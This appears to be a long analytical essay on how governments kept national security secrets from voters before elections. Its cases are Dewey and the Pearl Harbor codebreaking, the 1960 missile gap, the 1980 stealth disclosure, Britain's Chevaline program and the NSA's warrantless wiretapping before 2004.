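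Dewey stopped reading, but by then he had seen the word "cryptograph". According to HistoryNet, he told Clarke he already knew that the United States had been reading Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor and that at least two of them were still in use. He worried that accepting Marshall's terms would force him to keep quiet about things he knew or might learn from someone else. He also suspected that Roosevelt was behind the approach.

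Marshall dealt with the first objection in a second letter, dated 27 September, which the NSA declassified in 2013. Dewey would have to keep secret only what he did not already know and did not later learn from another source. Marshall also gave his word that neither Roosevelt nor the secretary of war knew about the letters. Only Admiral Ernest King, seven security officers and a secretary did. Dewey insisted on sharing the letter with a close adviser and keeping a copy under lock and key. He then dropped the matter.

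Marshall gave strong reasons for silence in the letter. Without the intercepts, he wrote, the American fleet would almost certainly have been about 3,000 miles out of place when Japan attacked Midway. Submarines were sinking Japanese convoys because the Navy knew their routes and sailing dates. The best information about Hitler's intentions in Europe came from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported his conversations with Hitler to Tokyo in one of these codes.

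But the letter also contained the government's answer to the charge Dewey was considering. Marshall wrote that the intercepts had not mentioned Hawaii until a final message, which the Americans did not obtain until 8 December, the day after the attack. If Marshall was right, Dewey's silence spared voters a false accusation that Roosevelt had known where Japan would strike, but it also kept from them the fairer question of how well officials had used the warnings they did have.

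Dewey could not test Marshall's account in public, and at least one statement in the letter was wrong. Marshall wrote that American agents had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal, that Japan had then changed its military attachés' code worldwide, and that the United States had lost a valuable source. He seems to have believed this, but according to the CIA history, Japan kept using the code and the Americans lost no access.

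Other Republicans still talked about Pearl Harbor. The Pittsburgh Press' *Roosevelt ‘dared’ on Pearl Harbor* (1944) reported on 20 October that Representative Melvin Maas of Minnesota was challenging the administration to deny that it had known of the attack six hours ahead. Voters therefore heard the accusation from a congressman, while Dewey, who knew about the intercepts, did not mention them. The historian Rofe, in *FDR's Closest Contender*, concludes that Dewey's decision to keep silent limited his ability to criticize how the administration had run the war. Nobody can say how many votes he lost as a result. Roosevelt won by more than seven percentage points, a large margin for one issue to overcome, and using the secret might have hurt Dewey, since the White House could have accused him of helping Japan.

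Telling Dewey more made exposure less likely in this case, because he already knew part of the secret and had a strong motive to use it, and Marshall gave him the rest on conditions. The briefing may also have changed how Dewey saw the issue. After the election, Marshall sent an officer to Albany to show him current intercepts, and Dewey asked whether Marshall wanted his help in suppressing an upcoming debate in Congress about Pearl Harbor. Marshall said he was not requesting that. The press did not report the affair until September 1945, after Roosevelt had died and the war had ended.

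### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". In November, Senator John F. Kennedy said the United States was losing the race in satellites and missiles and blamed complacency and budget cuts, according to an article in the student journal *Populo Volume 2 Issue 2*. He repeated the charge in 1960 as the Democratic candidate for president. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection from inside American intelligence, describes press reports claiming that the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers for intercontinental missiles and the United States had none. That year 47 percent of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in making missiles and rockets, according to the History News Network.

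The "missile gap" was partly a forecast. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that it came from comparing the number of missiles the United States planned to have with "reasonable, although erroneous" estimates of how many the Soviet Union would have. Photographs could show that the Soviets had few missiles at the time, but could not rule out that they would soon have many more.

Until the spring of 1960 the best photographs came from the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane that flew over Soviet territory. They suggested that any gap favoured the West. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, and President Dwight Eisenhower stopped the flights. As Gresham explains, the Corona photographic satellites then began to replace the lost coverage. Their first successful mission was in August, so analysts had less than three months to learn from the new pictures before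 Americans voted.

Historians disagree about how much this evidence proved at the time. According to the Wikipedia article *Missile gap*, Eisenhower knew conclusively that Kennedy was wrong. Richard Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, writes that later CIA reports put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles during the campaign at probably only three, but he adds that the agency's estimate at the time was incorrect. The CIA says both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggled to respond to what they then believed was a growing Soviet advantage, which is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower having proof. He probably had good grounds for confidence but did not know enough about the Soviet Union to settle the argument.

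Eisenhower answered Kennedy by repeatedly saying in public that there was no missile gap, but he did not publish the evidence. According to the History News Network, Eisenhower and Richard Nixon, his vice president and the Republican candidate, could not have challenged Kennedy without admitting that the U-2 existed. This may explain their caution before May 1960, but the U-2 was public knowledge after that. By the autumn, a better reason for withholding the photographs was that they would have shown the Soviets which places American cameras had covered and which they had missed. Corona was also still secret. Voters therefore had to take either Eisenhower's word or Kennedy's, and each man's party stood to gain if he was believed.

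It is also unclear what Kennedy knew. Some of his defenders have said that he made the charge because he had no access to the intelligence. But Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles* cites a letter in which Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told Eisenhower that he had briefed Kennedy on 23 July and Kennedy's running mate, Lyndon Johnson, on 28 July, on topics that included Soviet missiles. Reeves writes that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap. The briefing certainly took place, but this does not establish what Dulles said about the gap. If the agency's estimate was wrong, an honest summary of it could have left Kennedy some room to believe his charge.

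Kennedy could also argue that caution was sensible when nobody was sure. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* includes a version of this argument, that in an age of uncertainty the country should "err on the side of security". This is a reasonable argument for building more missiles, but it does not justify presenting a Soviet lead to voters as fact.

Kennedy won the popular vote by less than two-tenths of a percentage point. If one voter in a thousand had switched from Kennedy to Nixon, Nixon would have received more votes. That is about one in every 470 voters who thought the Soviets were ahead, if voters were as likely as other Americans to think so. The same arithmetic would make almost any other issue decisive too, so it doesn't show that the missile gap decided the election. The poll also didn't measure why people voted as they did. Some of those who feared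 Soviet missiles would have supported Kennedy anyway, and others may have trusted Nixon more to deal with the danger.

On the day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower told him that there was no missile gap and that the United States had a huge advantage. That month the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy looked through the Corona photographs themselves. When reporters asked Kennedy about the gap on 8 February 1961, he said it would be "premature to reach a judgment", which Reeves calls a lie. John Bird writes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that Kennedy received intelligence estimates in September that the gap was a myth.

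Secrecy in this case hurt the party in power, because Kennedy asked voters to punish Republicans for a failure that had not happened. Kennedy died before the next presidential election, so voters never had a chance to judge him for the mistake. Johnson, the Democratic candidate in 1964, had received the same briefing from Dulles.

### The stealth announcement

In 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber, which his opponents cited as evidence that he was weak on defence. That year the Pentagon also placed its research on aircraft that radar could barely detect, later known as stealth, under its strictest secrecy rules. Few members of Congress, if any, knew about the program, according to *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), a report by the House Armed Services Committee's investigations subcommittee. Most of the secret came out over two months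 in the summer of 1980, while Carter was running for re-election against Ronald Reagan.

| Date in 1980 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June | The Washington Post described a secret new bomber that radar could not see. Officials decided to ignore the article |
| 14 August | A second Post article appeared. Aviation Week also reported on the program around this time |
| 18 August | William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, offered details to the editor of the Armed Forces Journal |
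| 20 August | Perry briefed the House committee and stressed secrecy. ABC News showed drawings of the aircraft that evening |
| 22 August | Perry and Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, announced the program at a press conference |
| 26 August | The Pentagon first asked for an investigation of the August leaks |
| 27 August | The House subcommittee opened its hearings |

In his statement, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown’s “Invisible” Aircraft* (2006) reprints in shortened form, Brown praised a major advance that would let American aircraft get past existing air defences. He said the leaks had made it no longer credible to deny the program existed.

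He later told the subcommittee that he had considered three responses. Reporters would have taken silence as confirmation and competed for more details. Trying to discredit the articles would have meant deceiving the public, which he thought wrong as well as impractical. He chose to admit that the program existed and to draw a stricter line around its technical details, as a "firebreak". Perry testified that he had warned Brown after the June article that the program could not stay hidden much longer, because more and more officials, legislators and contractors had to know about it. He had preferred a controlled announcement to a series of leaks. Carter told an interviewer, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project, that the first article had been critical of his administration and that the Republicans had created the campaign issue.

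Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral who had led the Navy, gave the subcommittee a very different account. He testified that sources in the Pentagon and White House had told him Carter himself decided to leak information about stealth so that Brown would have an excuse to announce it. He named David Aaron, a White House national security official, as the source of the Post's August article. Aaron denied this in an affidavit, and the White House, in a statement archived by The American Presidency Project, said the Post's own reporter had called the charge false. Aaron had not testified in person when Congress left for the election because the White House and the subcommittee were arguing over executive privilege, the president's claim to keep advisers' communications confidential.

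The subcommittee said it did not have enough evidence to decide whether Zumwalt was right about the leaks. But it concluded that Brown had held the press conference to make the administration look good in an election year, not to limit the damage, as he claimed. Its strongest evidence was what officials had done that August. Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of the Armed Forces Journal, had held back a detailed article on stealth in 1978 at the Pentagon's request. Two years later Perry was pressing him to publish new information by 21 August, although Schemmer said it would be irresponsible. An official who only wanted to stop leaks would hardly have done this, and the Pentagon would probably not have waited until the day before the hearings to ask who was responsible for the leaks.

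However, the subcommittee treated the two motives as alternatives, when both could have played a part. The leaks may have made an announcement sensible, and the campaign may have influenced when Brown made it and how proudly he spoke. Perry had a good point about the growing number of people who knew, and he had raised it with Brown before the August leaks. The subcommittee's members also had a grievance of their own, and one complained that ABC's viewers had received clearer information than the committee. But the report is hard to dismiss as a partisan attack on Carter, because a fellow Democrat, Samuel Stratton, chaired the subcommittee and no member objected to the report.

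Voters heard the accusation before the election but did not get the findings until after it. Reagan and his allies made the accusation during the campaign, and Reagan's senior defence adviser called the disclosure politically motivated in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane*. Carter had ordered an FBI investigation, as NZPA's *F.B.I. probe of leak* reported, but in January 1981 the investigators were still trying to determine whether anyone had authorized the leaks. The subcommittee approved its report on 3 February, two weeks after Carter had left office. He had lost by almost ten percentage points, so any gain from the announcement was far too small to win him the election.

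### Disclosure as a campaign tactic

Brown could make the announcement because he had imposed the special secrecy himself. He told the subcommittee that Pentagon rules therefore gave him exclusive authority to lift it whenever he chose. The subcommittee received no document recording when or why he had lifted it. A challenger has no such authority. If Reagan had described the aircraft first, Carter could have accused him of endangering the country, much as Roosevelt could have accused Dewey. The Des Moines Register editorial *'Leaking' for Political Gain* (1980) complained that officials leak a secret when it suits them and appeal to national security when the secret is embarrassing. Incumbents do not always use this advantage, as Eisenhower's restraint in 1960 shows.

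Selective disclosure can mislead people even when it is all true. Brown said the technology worked and test aircraft had flown. But he would not show the aircraft, and he called the need for a new bomber "an open question in my mind", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue*. The subcommittee thought a stealth bomber was at least ten years away. Voters judging whether Carter was right to cancel the B-1 learned that a better aircraft might be possible, but not whether he would build it.

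Voters also cannot tell how many other secret programs failed when an administration announces a success. If an administration has ten secret programs and announces only the three that succeed, the public sees three successes and no failures. Voters could draw conclusions from the silence about the other seven only if they knew there were ten.

The subcommittee's proposals would not have solved this problem. The subcommittee wanted a panel of intelligence officials, security officials and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review any decision to release the most important military secrets, and it wanted the Pentagon to answer leaks with "no comment". These rules would have made it harder for an administration to time a flattering announcement, but they would not have led to the release of anything unflattering. The subcommittee also suggested penalties for publishing vital secrets, like those in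 Britain's Official Secrets Act, which would have left voters with even less information.

The 1980 announcement did not reveal the F-117, which was already in full-scale development and would become the first stealth aircraft the Air Force used in combat. It first flew in June 1981, and the first unit was ready for operations in October 1983, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*. The program stayed classified until November 1988, when the public first saw a photograph of the aircraft, according to the Air Force Materiel Command. The disclosure came just after that year's presidential election, the fifth national election since full-scale development began. For most of that time, Americans knew that stealth technology existed, but the government had not told them it had a stealth aircraft ready for combat.

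## Chevaline: a British warhead program hidden through three general elections

Chevaline was a British program to help nuclear missiles get past the defences around Moscow. A few Conservative ministers approved its development in October 1973, but the government did not announce it until January 1980, when it put the cost at about £1 billion. Britain held three general elections in between. The governing party changed after two of them, and both times the new ministers continued the program. British opposition leaders mostly lacked the motive Dewey had in 1944 to reveal what he knew, because the leaders of both parties able to form a government wanted Chevaline.

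### Getting past Moscow's defences

From 1969 Britain relied mainly on four submarines carrying American Polaris missiles with British warheads. That January, British intelligence reported that the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. British planners wanted to be able to hit Moscow even without American support, a requirement known as the Moscow Criterion. *The British Labour Government and the development of Chevaline, 1974–79* (Stoddart, 2010) describes Chevaline as a home-grown way to meet this requirement. The upgrade gave the missile a new front end that carried two warheads instead of three and used the freed space for decoys, so that the defenders would face more apparent targets than they could shoot down.

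The work began under Harold Wilson's Labour government, whose ministers discussed improving Polaris in December 1967, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office were in favour. The Treasury and the Department of Economic Affairs wanted to abandon the whole nuclear force as quickly as possible because they thought the country had better uses for the money. Ministers ordered further studies. In 1968 Lord Rothschild, dissenting from an official inquiry into the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, correctly warned that improving Polaris would lead to open-ended spending. Voters could have followed this debate without technical knowledge, since it was about money and whether Britain should have nuclear weapons at all, but ministers and officials held it in private.

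Edward Heath's Conservatives won the 1970 election and inherited the studies, by then codenamed Super Antelope. On 12 September 1973, with the research money due to run out at the end of the month, Heath and three other ministers provided more. The same group approved full development on 30 October.

### A handful of ministers

Wilson returned to office in March 1974, leading a minority government. On 5 April, after talking to James Callaghan, the foreign secretary, and Denis Healey, the chancellor, he approved a nuclear test in Nevada that Heath's government had planned for the program. The test took place on 24 May. Wilson wrote a paper explaining it to the full Cabinet, but his colleagues did not see the paper until 12 September because other business had taken up their last meeting before the summer break.

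In June a working party told ministers that Super Antelope had already cost £50 million. It advised that without the upgrade Polaris could still threaten undefended cities but might not get through to Moscow. A paper in July estimated that improving Polaris would cost about £170 million over ten years. On 20 November, six weeks after the second election of the year, the full Cabinet agreed to keep the nuclear force. Wilson told the Cabinet that the planned improvements were "relatively cheap". Some ministers dissented.

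By 1977 the estimated cost had risen to £810 million. Callaghan, who had become prime minister the year before, decided with a small group of ministers to continue the program. British ministers are supposed to share responsibility for major decisions in Cabinet, where a minister who disagrees can argue or resign. Ministers outside Callaghan's group had not heard of the decision, so they could not argue against it or resign over it.

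Clement Attlee's Labour government had also hidden the cost of the first British atomic bomb from Parliament, much as American officials had used a vague budget heading during the war. In October 1946 two of his economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, argued that Britain could not afford a plant to make uranium for the bomb. On 8 January 1947, at the only meeting of a committee called GEN 163, Attlee and five other ministers authorized work on atomic weapons. Dalton and Cripps were not on the committee. In May 1948 the defence minister told the House of Commons that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but he refused to say more. Voters in the elections of 1950 and 1951 could therefore have known that Britain was developing the bomb, but not what it cost.

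After Winston Churchill defeated Attlee in the 1951 election, officials briefed him on 12 December on how Attlee had concealed the spending. An MP quoted in Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, remembered reading that Churchill was surprised to find that £100 million had been spent on the project. If he was, he did not hesitate for long, and he authorized a test of the bomb two days after the briefing.

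### What Labour told voters

In its October 1974 election manifesto, reprinted in the Labour Party's *Labour manifestos*, Labour said it had "renounced any intention of moving towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons" and promised to save several hundred million pounds a year on defence over time.

| Election | What ministers had decided in private | What the parties told voters | Result |
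|---|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | Heath's group had approved development | Nothing about Chevaline | No majority; Labour took office |
| October 1974 | Wilson had continued the work and approved a test | Labour had renounced a "new generation" | Labour majority of 3 |
| May 1979 | Callaghan's group had continued despite an estimate of £810 million | Labour repeated its renunciation; the Conservatives promised an effective deterrent | Conservative majority of 43 |

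Ministers argued that an upgrade was not a new generation of weapons because Britain would keep the same submarines and missiles. It would not buy Poseidon, the American successor to Polaris, or fit Polaris with MIRVs, which are warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Roy Mason, the defence secretary, gave this answer to three Labour MPs (Hansard, 1975). He had already defended the Nevada test publicly, saying in a BBC report reprinted by the Macau Daily Times that it broke no manifesto pledge and that cancelling it would have meant deciding prematurely to give up the nuclear force.

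This argument is defensible on a narrow reading of the pledge. But the manifesto and the MPs' questions referred to a new generation of weapons, whereas Mason's answer referred to a new generation of missiles. A missile with a redesigned front end, hardened warheads and decoys is arguably a new weapon on an old rocket. In 1980 the government thought replacing Polaris entirely might cost £4 billion to £5 billion, so Chevaline cost between a fifth and a quarter as much as a new force. Someone who read the manifesto in 1974 would hardly have expected the party to spend on that scale. Voters did not know the facts, though some might still have accepted Mason's distinction if they had.

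By the late 1970s Chevaline was an "open secret" among informed people, according to the historian Salisbury. Nuclear tests and construction work were hard to hide, and journalists kept reporting that the government was improving Polaris, so MPs could ask about it. In January 1979, according to Hansard (1979), the Labour MP Stan Newens asked whether spending on nuclear weapons and recent tests had departed from the manifesto. Fred Mulley, by then defence secretary, replied that the government was keeping the existing force effective and had "no plans for a successor generation". Newens's question was almost exactly the right one, but without an official cost figure he could not show how much Mulley's description covered.

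Mulley's answer also omitted that he and three other ministers had been discussing a replacement for Polaris since the previous year, without the full Cabinet's knowledge. Ten days before the answer, President Carter had privately agreed to supply Trident, a newer American missile, if a British Cabinet asked for it. "No plans" was accurate only in that the ministers had not yet made a decision. Labour called for "a full and informed debate" before any decision in its manifesto that April.

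### The announcement and the audit

On 24 January 1980 Francis Pym, the Conservative defence secretary, opened what he said was the first Commons debate on nuclear weapons for 15 years. He gave the program's name, its general purpose and its cost of about £1 billion (Hansard, 1980). He said Heath's government had "pressed ahead" with it and Labour had "continued and sustained" it. Development was nearly complete, so MPs learned the cost when there was little left to decide. The government won the vote at the end of the debate by 308 to 52, but an MP later pointed out that the motion was to adjourn and did not mention any particular weapon (Hansard, 1980).

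Labour's leading speakers did not attack the program. William Rodgers, who replied for the party, asked for more information about the choice of a successor to Polaris and said that secrecy existed to protect the public and was "not for the convenience of Government". His complaint applied at least as well to Labour's own record. Mulley agreed that the improvements should continue and spent most of his speech on other matters.

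The Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines government spending, published a critical report in 1982. Its later chairman, Robert Sheldon, summarized the findings in Hansard (1984). The expected cost had risen from £175 million in 1972 to £1 billion. Inflation accounted for much of the increase, but the cost had still tripled in real terms, to £530 million at 1972 prices. The program was also five years late. The committee found it unacceptable that the government had spent so much without accounting to Parliament, but took no position on whether Britain needed Chevaline.

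The 1977 estimate of £810 million was equal to £494 million at 1972 prices, so Callaghan's group already knew about nine-tenths of the eventual real cost increase when it decided to continue. Voters could have judged this overspending at the 1979 election if ministers had told them about it.

Sheldon also said that members of the Cabinet had been "completely unaware" of the project. This is hard to reconcile with the November 1974 meeting, at which Wilson told the full Cabinet about planned improvements to Polaris. Both accounts could be partly right, since ministers who heard about relatively cheap improvements in 1974 may never have learned that these had become one of the largest projects in the defence budget.

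Even after the announcement, Parliament had trouble finding out what it had not been told. In January 1982, Viscount Trenchard, a defence minister, could not tell the House of Lords when the government had first informed Parliament about the program (Hansard, 1982). He also did not answer another peer who asked which heading of the defence estimates had contained the money.

The committee won a lasting change in 1982, when the Ministry of Defence agreed to tell it about secret projects costing more than £250 million, according to a later committee document from the UK Parliament. But a memorandum attached to the committee's report allowed the ministry to withhold information from Parliament, or even from the committee, in some cases, as George Younger, then defence secretary, explained in Hansard (1987). In those cases the government's auditor would expect to consult the committee's chairman.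 The ministry soon left a secret project called Zircon out of its regular statement to the committee, and an MP asked why in Hansard (1987). In its report on the ministry's accounts for 2024–25, the committee was still complaining that Parliament cannot properly examine nuclear spending, which had reached £10.9 billion a year, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*.

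### Why three elections changed nothing

Even a voter who knew all about Chevaline in October 1974 could not have opposed it by voting for either major party, since the Conservatives had approved its development and Labour was continuing it. The voter could have stayed at home or supported a smaller party, and because Labour won a majority of only three seats, a modest number of such protests in the right constituencies might have mattered. But if Labour had lost as a result, Heath would probably have benefited, and he would presumably have continued the program.

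Exposure might have had more effect inside the Labour Party. Many Labour members wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons, and some MPs were already asking awkward questions. A rebellion would probably not have stopped Chevaline by itself, because Conservative MPs could have voted with the government to save it. But it could have seriously damaged Wilson. With a majority of three, he could lose a vote on any other subject if two of his own MPs joined a united opposition.

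Heath and his former colleagues could have caused this trouble at any time after March 1974. Pozen's point about rival parties exposing each other did not hold, because the Conservatives had started the program and wanted it to succeed. They may well have judged that embarrassing Wilson was not worth the risk of his party forcing him to cancel it.

By January 1980 voters could also no longer remove the people most responsible. Heath and Wilson had left office years before, and voters had removed Callaghan's government the previous May without an official account of what it had done. At the next election, in 1983, a vote against Labour for its secrecy would have been a vote for the Conservatives. Each party could also spread the blame. Trenchard told the Lords that Labour had taken the main funding decision in 1974, at an estimated £240 million, after Heath's government had agreed to the program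 in principle. He took this as evidence of "all-party belief" in it. Agreement between the parties suggests that Chevaline was not one leader's mistake, but it is weaker evidence of public support, since neither party had asked voters about the program.

### The deterrent or the party?

Secrecy had a real military purpose. Decoys work only if the enemy cannot tell them from warheads, so their design had to stay secret. Announcing the upgrade would also have meant admitting that the existing missiles might not reach Moscow, and Soviet leaders might have taken Britain's threat less seriously until the new version was ready. On this view, Pym chose a sensible time to announce the program because development was almost finished.

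But these considerations do not explain why Wilson kept even the program's existence and cost from the public. According to Salisbury, Heath's government had planned to disclose the program in the annual defence white paper, a published statement of policy. It evidently thought this would not ruin the deterrent, at a time when the system was much further from completion than in 1980. Wilson scrapped the plan, and Salisbury concludes that he did so to avoid accusations that Labour was breaking its manifesto commitments. In 1980, more than two years before the system entered service in the summer of 1982, Pym announced its name, purpose and cost while withholding the technical details.

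An earlier Conservative government had been more open about a much bigger step. Churchill's Cabinet agreed in July 1954 to make a hydrogen bomb. The government announced the decision in February 1955, three months before a general election and more than two years before Britain first tested one. The Conservatives then won the election with a larger majority. The comparison is imperfect because the hydrogen bomb did not raise the same worry about advertising a weakness, but it shows that ministers could tell voters about an unfinished nuclear weapon without revealing how it worked.

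Party unity explains only part of the secrecy. The Conservatives also said nothing for the four months between approving development and the February 1974 election, and Pym waited more than eight months after taking office, although neither government had made a promise like Labour's. Habit and military caution probably account for some of that delay. For 1974 to 1979, the evidence fits the view that security justified hiding the design, while fear of a row within the Labour Party kept the program's existence and cost hidden as well. Manifesto pledges are supposed to help voters hold a government to its word, but Labour's promise of no new generation of weapons added to the motive for secrecy because the government had more to lose by admitting what it was building.

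## Warrantless wiretapping and the 2004 election

On 4 October 2001, just over three weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States without court orders. The program, which the NSA code-named Stellar Wind, ran through the 2002 midterm and 2004 presidential elections before the public learned of it. British opposition leaders had kept quiet about Chevaline because they wanted the warhead, whereas those who kept quiet in 2004 included the editors of The New York Times, whose reporters had learned about the surveillance before the election.

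### What Bush authorized

The main official account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI. They had to omit much of the program from it, but gave Congress the details in a longer, classified version (2009). The government released a censored copy of that version in April 2015, after The New York Times sued for it, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General announced.

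The NSA intercepted the content of international phone calls and internet messages when it believed that one party was involved in terrorism. It also collected records in bulk, covering whole populations rather than named suspects. These records were metadata, which for a phone call means the two numbers and the date, time and length, but not what anyone said. An analyst could enter a suspect's number and get a list of the numbers in contact with it, and then of the numbers in contact with those. In 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see only one in every four million of the phone records it held, but it had to hold the rest for the searches to work.

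The first authorization went further, allowing the NSA to intercept calls made entirely within the United States. General Michael Hayden, the agency's director, told the inspectors general that he did not realize this until it was raised by David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, who had drafted the document. Hayden declined to use the power. The authorization also covered all communications between the United States and Afghanistan, as the journalist Sanchez points out, although Bush and his officials later described the program as limited to people linked to al-Qaeda.

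The program bypassed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. Hayden thought this process was too slow. In the days after the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee asked the NSA to help it draft an amendment that would let the president authorize wiretaps without the court. The agency's top lawyer wrote to the White House on 20 September to ask whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no reply and could not determine why nobody had pursued the amendment. Congress would probably have been receptive, since it passed another surveillance law, the USA PATRIOT Act, by large majorities that October. Al-Qaeda would have learned from a public change in the law that the rules were looser, but not whose calls the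 NSA was monitoring.

### One lawyer and a few legislators

Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the program on the day he learned of it. The first legal opinion to address it directly came four weeks later. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote it without the office's usual review, and his supervisor did not know the program existed. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not mention that FISA allows wiretapping without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime wiretapping and set a limit. The Justice Department's inspector general said that relying on a single lawyer was "extraordinary and inappropriate."

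Bush decided who could know about the program, apart from the people who ran it. Until the spring of 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew, and the only judge on the special court who knew was its presiding judge. Hayden first briefed the senior Republican and Democrat on each congressional intelligence committee on 25 October 2001. Officials gave members of Congress and their staff 17 briefings before the press exposed the program and about 32 afterward. Hayden recalled that nobody at any of the briefings suggested stopping the program.

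The members of Congress briefed on the program were badly placed to raise it with voters. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, by then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not fully evaluate the program because the rules prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers. Bob Graham, one of the four legislators at the first briefing, sought the Democratic presidential nomination that year, but he could not have raised the subject in his campaign without revealing classified information.

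The program changed after two more lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, read Yoo's work. Philbin took over from Yoo in 2003, and Goldsmith joined him that November as the new head of the office. They found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing and so could not justify it. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed. Ashcroft fell seriously ill on 4 March 2004, a week before the authorization expired. This left Comey in charge, and he refused to approve the renewal.

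On the afternoon of 10 March, Cheney and other officials met eight congressional leaders, with nobody from the Justice Department present. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said the leaders had agreed that the program should continue. Three of the Democrats, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, denied this. Four of the eight stood for re-election that November, and Daschle lost, but their constituents could not take into account what they had said in the meeting.

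That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room for his signature. According to Comey, Ashcroft pointed to him and said that Comey, not he, was the attorney general. Bush renewed the program the next morning without the department's approval. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, prepared to resign. After speaking to Comey and Mueller, Bush gave way on 17 March. Two days later he withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped on 26 March, according to the draft NSA history quoted in emptywheel's *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013). Collection resumed after the special court's presiding judge approved it in July on a new legal theory.

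Pozen's imaginary assassination plot depended on the possibility that telling a handful of lawyers matters more than their number suggests. Within the government, the threat of resignation worked in about a week. It may have been stronger because 2004 was an election year and reporters would have wanted to know why the head of the FBI had quit, although the inspectors general do not indicate that Bush was thinking of the election.

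In April 2004, a month after the dispute, Bush told an audience in Buffalo that when the government chased terrorists it was "getting a court order before we do so". The Wikipedia article *NSA warrantless surveillance controversy* contrasts this remark with the program. Bush was defending the PATRIOT Act, and the White House later said that he had meant only wiretaps under that law, but few listeners could have guessed that the government was also wiretapping without court orders.

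### The story the Times held

James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, two Times reporters, learned of the eavesdropping in the fall of 2004. The administration asked the paper not to publish. Bill Keller, the executive editor, agreed, and later explained his decision in a statement to Salon (2005). He said officials had argued that an article would alert terrorists to weaknesses in their communications and deprive the country of an effective tool. They had also assured the editors that everyone involved was satisfied with the program's legal checks and that the program raised no legal questions.

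The second assurance was badly misleading. That March, the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI had nearly resigned over the program's legality. Bush had since ended some of the disputed activities, so an official might honestly have said that the doubts were settled, but not that there had been none. Keller said the paper changed its mind partly because further reporting had shown that officials' misgivings were more serious than the editors had understood. The paper had also found a way to describe the program without exposing methods that were not already public.

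| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fall 2004 | Risen and Lichtblau draft the story, and the administration asks the Times to hold it |
| 2 November 2004 | Bush wins re-election |
| Early December 2005 | Bush meets the paper's publisher and executive editor in the Oval Office |
| 16 December 2005 | The story appears in print, a day after its release online |
| 17 December 2005 | Bush confirms part of the program |
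| January 2006 | Risen's book, which also describes the program, goes on sale |
| August 2006 | Keller admits that the paper held drafts before the election |

In *Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts*, Risen and Lichtblau (2005) reported that the White House had asked The New York Times not to publish the story and that the paper had delayed it for a year. The article appeared in December 2005, and a year earlier was a month after the election, so readers could reasonably conclude that the delay had not affected the vote. Within days, a Los Angeles Times article, which Newswatch reposted as *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story* (2005), reported that the editors had debated before the election whether to publish. According to CJR's *Calame Wants Answers, Bloggers Want More* (2006), Byron Calame, the Times's public editor, sent executive editor Bill Keller and the publisher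 28 questions about the story, which they refused to answer.

Keller finally told Calame the following August that the paper had delayed drafts before the election, according to a Calame column quoted by Daily Kos. Salon (2006) reported that the drafts had existed for weeks and that the most important discussion took place on the eve of the vote. Keller also gave a new reason, saying that fairness was a factor in holding a new draft only days before the election, and Calame agreed that a candidate needs several days to a week to answer a damaging article (quoted in emptywheel's *The Gray Lady's Gray Area*).

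This is a sensible rule for an accusation that surprises a candidate in the last weekend of a campaign. It fits this story less well, because the White House had known about the article long enough to argue against it and could have had an answer ready. The rule also gives officials an incentive to keep editors talking until the last week, when fairness becomes a further reason to hold the story past the election. Holding the story also favoured the candidate who had authorized the program.

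Journalists familiar with discussions at the New York Times told the Los Angeles Times that the story ran when it did because Risen's book was about to reveal the secret. *LA Times probes NY Times* (Kennedy, 2005) noted that Keller denied this and said the story ran when it was ready. Keller's reasons may explain why the editors became willing to publish, but the book better explains why they did so in December. The program was going to become public in January anyway, so holding the story would have protected nothing, and the paper would have lost its scoop.

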